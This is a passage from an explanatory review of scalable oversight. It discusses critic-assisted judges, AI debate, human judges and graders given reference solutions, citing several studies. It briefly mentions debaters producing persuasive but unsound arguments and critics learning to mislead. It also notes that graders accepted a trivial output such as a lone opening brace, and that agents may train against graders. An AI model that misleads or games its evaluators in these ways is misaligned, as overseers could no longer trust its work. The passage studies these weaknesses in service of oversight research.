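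The second condition may be weaker than it looks. In the later analysis, Elasky and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-35B's recall, a measure of how many cases it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but they suspect that judges mostly approve whatever the critic says. A judge that does this is only as reliable as its critic. The work on correlated errors suggests that a critic from the same family as the agent may miss the same problems the agent misses.

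A reader objected that this setting is closer to an assisted grader than to debate, since the critic is free to agree and nobody trains it to win. Elasky and colleagues acknowledged that the format is not adversarial. This may also explain why replies to the critic added nothing in their experiments, while a reply helped the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' study. A critic that hasn't been trained to win has not yet learned to mislead, so the judge has less need for a reply.

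#### People as judges

None of these judges is a model of a particular person. Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and policy had similar architectures and training data, and that a person overseeing a superhuman system could fail in different ways. Their experiment more closely matches a case they say may arise in practice, where AI developers use an earlier model to judge the next one. They also expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on subjective tasks, where there is no definitive answer.

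Experiments with people have had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, early studies in which people debated questions about a long text did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Later work found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4. Elasky and colleagues note that the gains in such studies are larger when the judge can't see the text and depends on the debaters to quote from it. In that case debate supplies missing information, which is easier than making up for missing ability. Those judges are more like the engineer who lacks one fact about an alloy than a person who can't follow the agent's reasoning at all.

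Engels and colleagues' estimate of about even odds for debate across a 400-point gap also came from language-model judges. For a human model, an experimenter would also have to test whether the model follows a debate as well as the person does, and whether a critic can find mistakes that the model makes but the person wouldn't.

### Evaluators with reference solutions

A designer can also give the evaluator information that the agent doesn't have. Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders Should Cheat*, gave language-model graders correct solutions or problem-specific guidelines. With this help, weaker models could rate the answers of stronger ones. The graders did better than individual human raters on one test and came close to expert human graders on Olympiad-level mathematics problems.

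The grader now only has to compare two solutions, rather than solve the problem itself. This avoids the main weakness of judges that commit to an answer first, which is that they reject correct work they couldn't have produced. But unlike Freivalds' test, a comparison doesn't limit the chance of accepting a wrong answer. Some of the judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments accepted a lone opening brace, even though they also had the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues measured how well graders rate existing answers, not how accurate they remain when an agent trains against them.

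Someone also has to write the reference material. A specialist in marine structures could write a checklist for the model of the engineer, including a line about alloys in seawater, and the model could then apply it to thousands of repair plans. The checklist transfers the specialist's knowledge with little effort, and it works even if the agent is much better than the engineer at designing piers. But if the agent proposes a floating pier that the specialist never considered, the evaluator has to rely on its own judgment.
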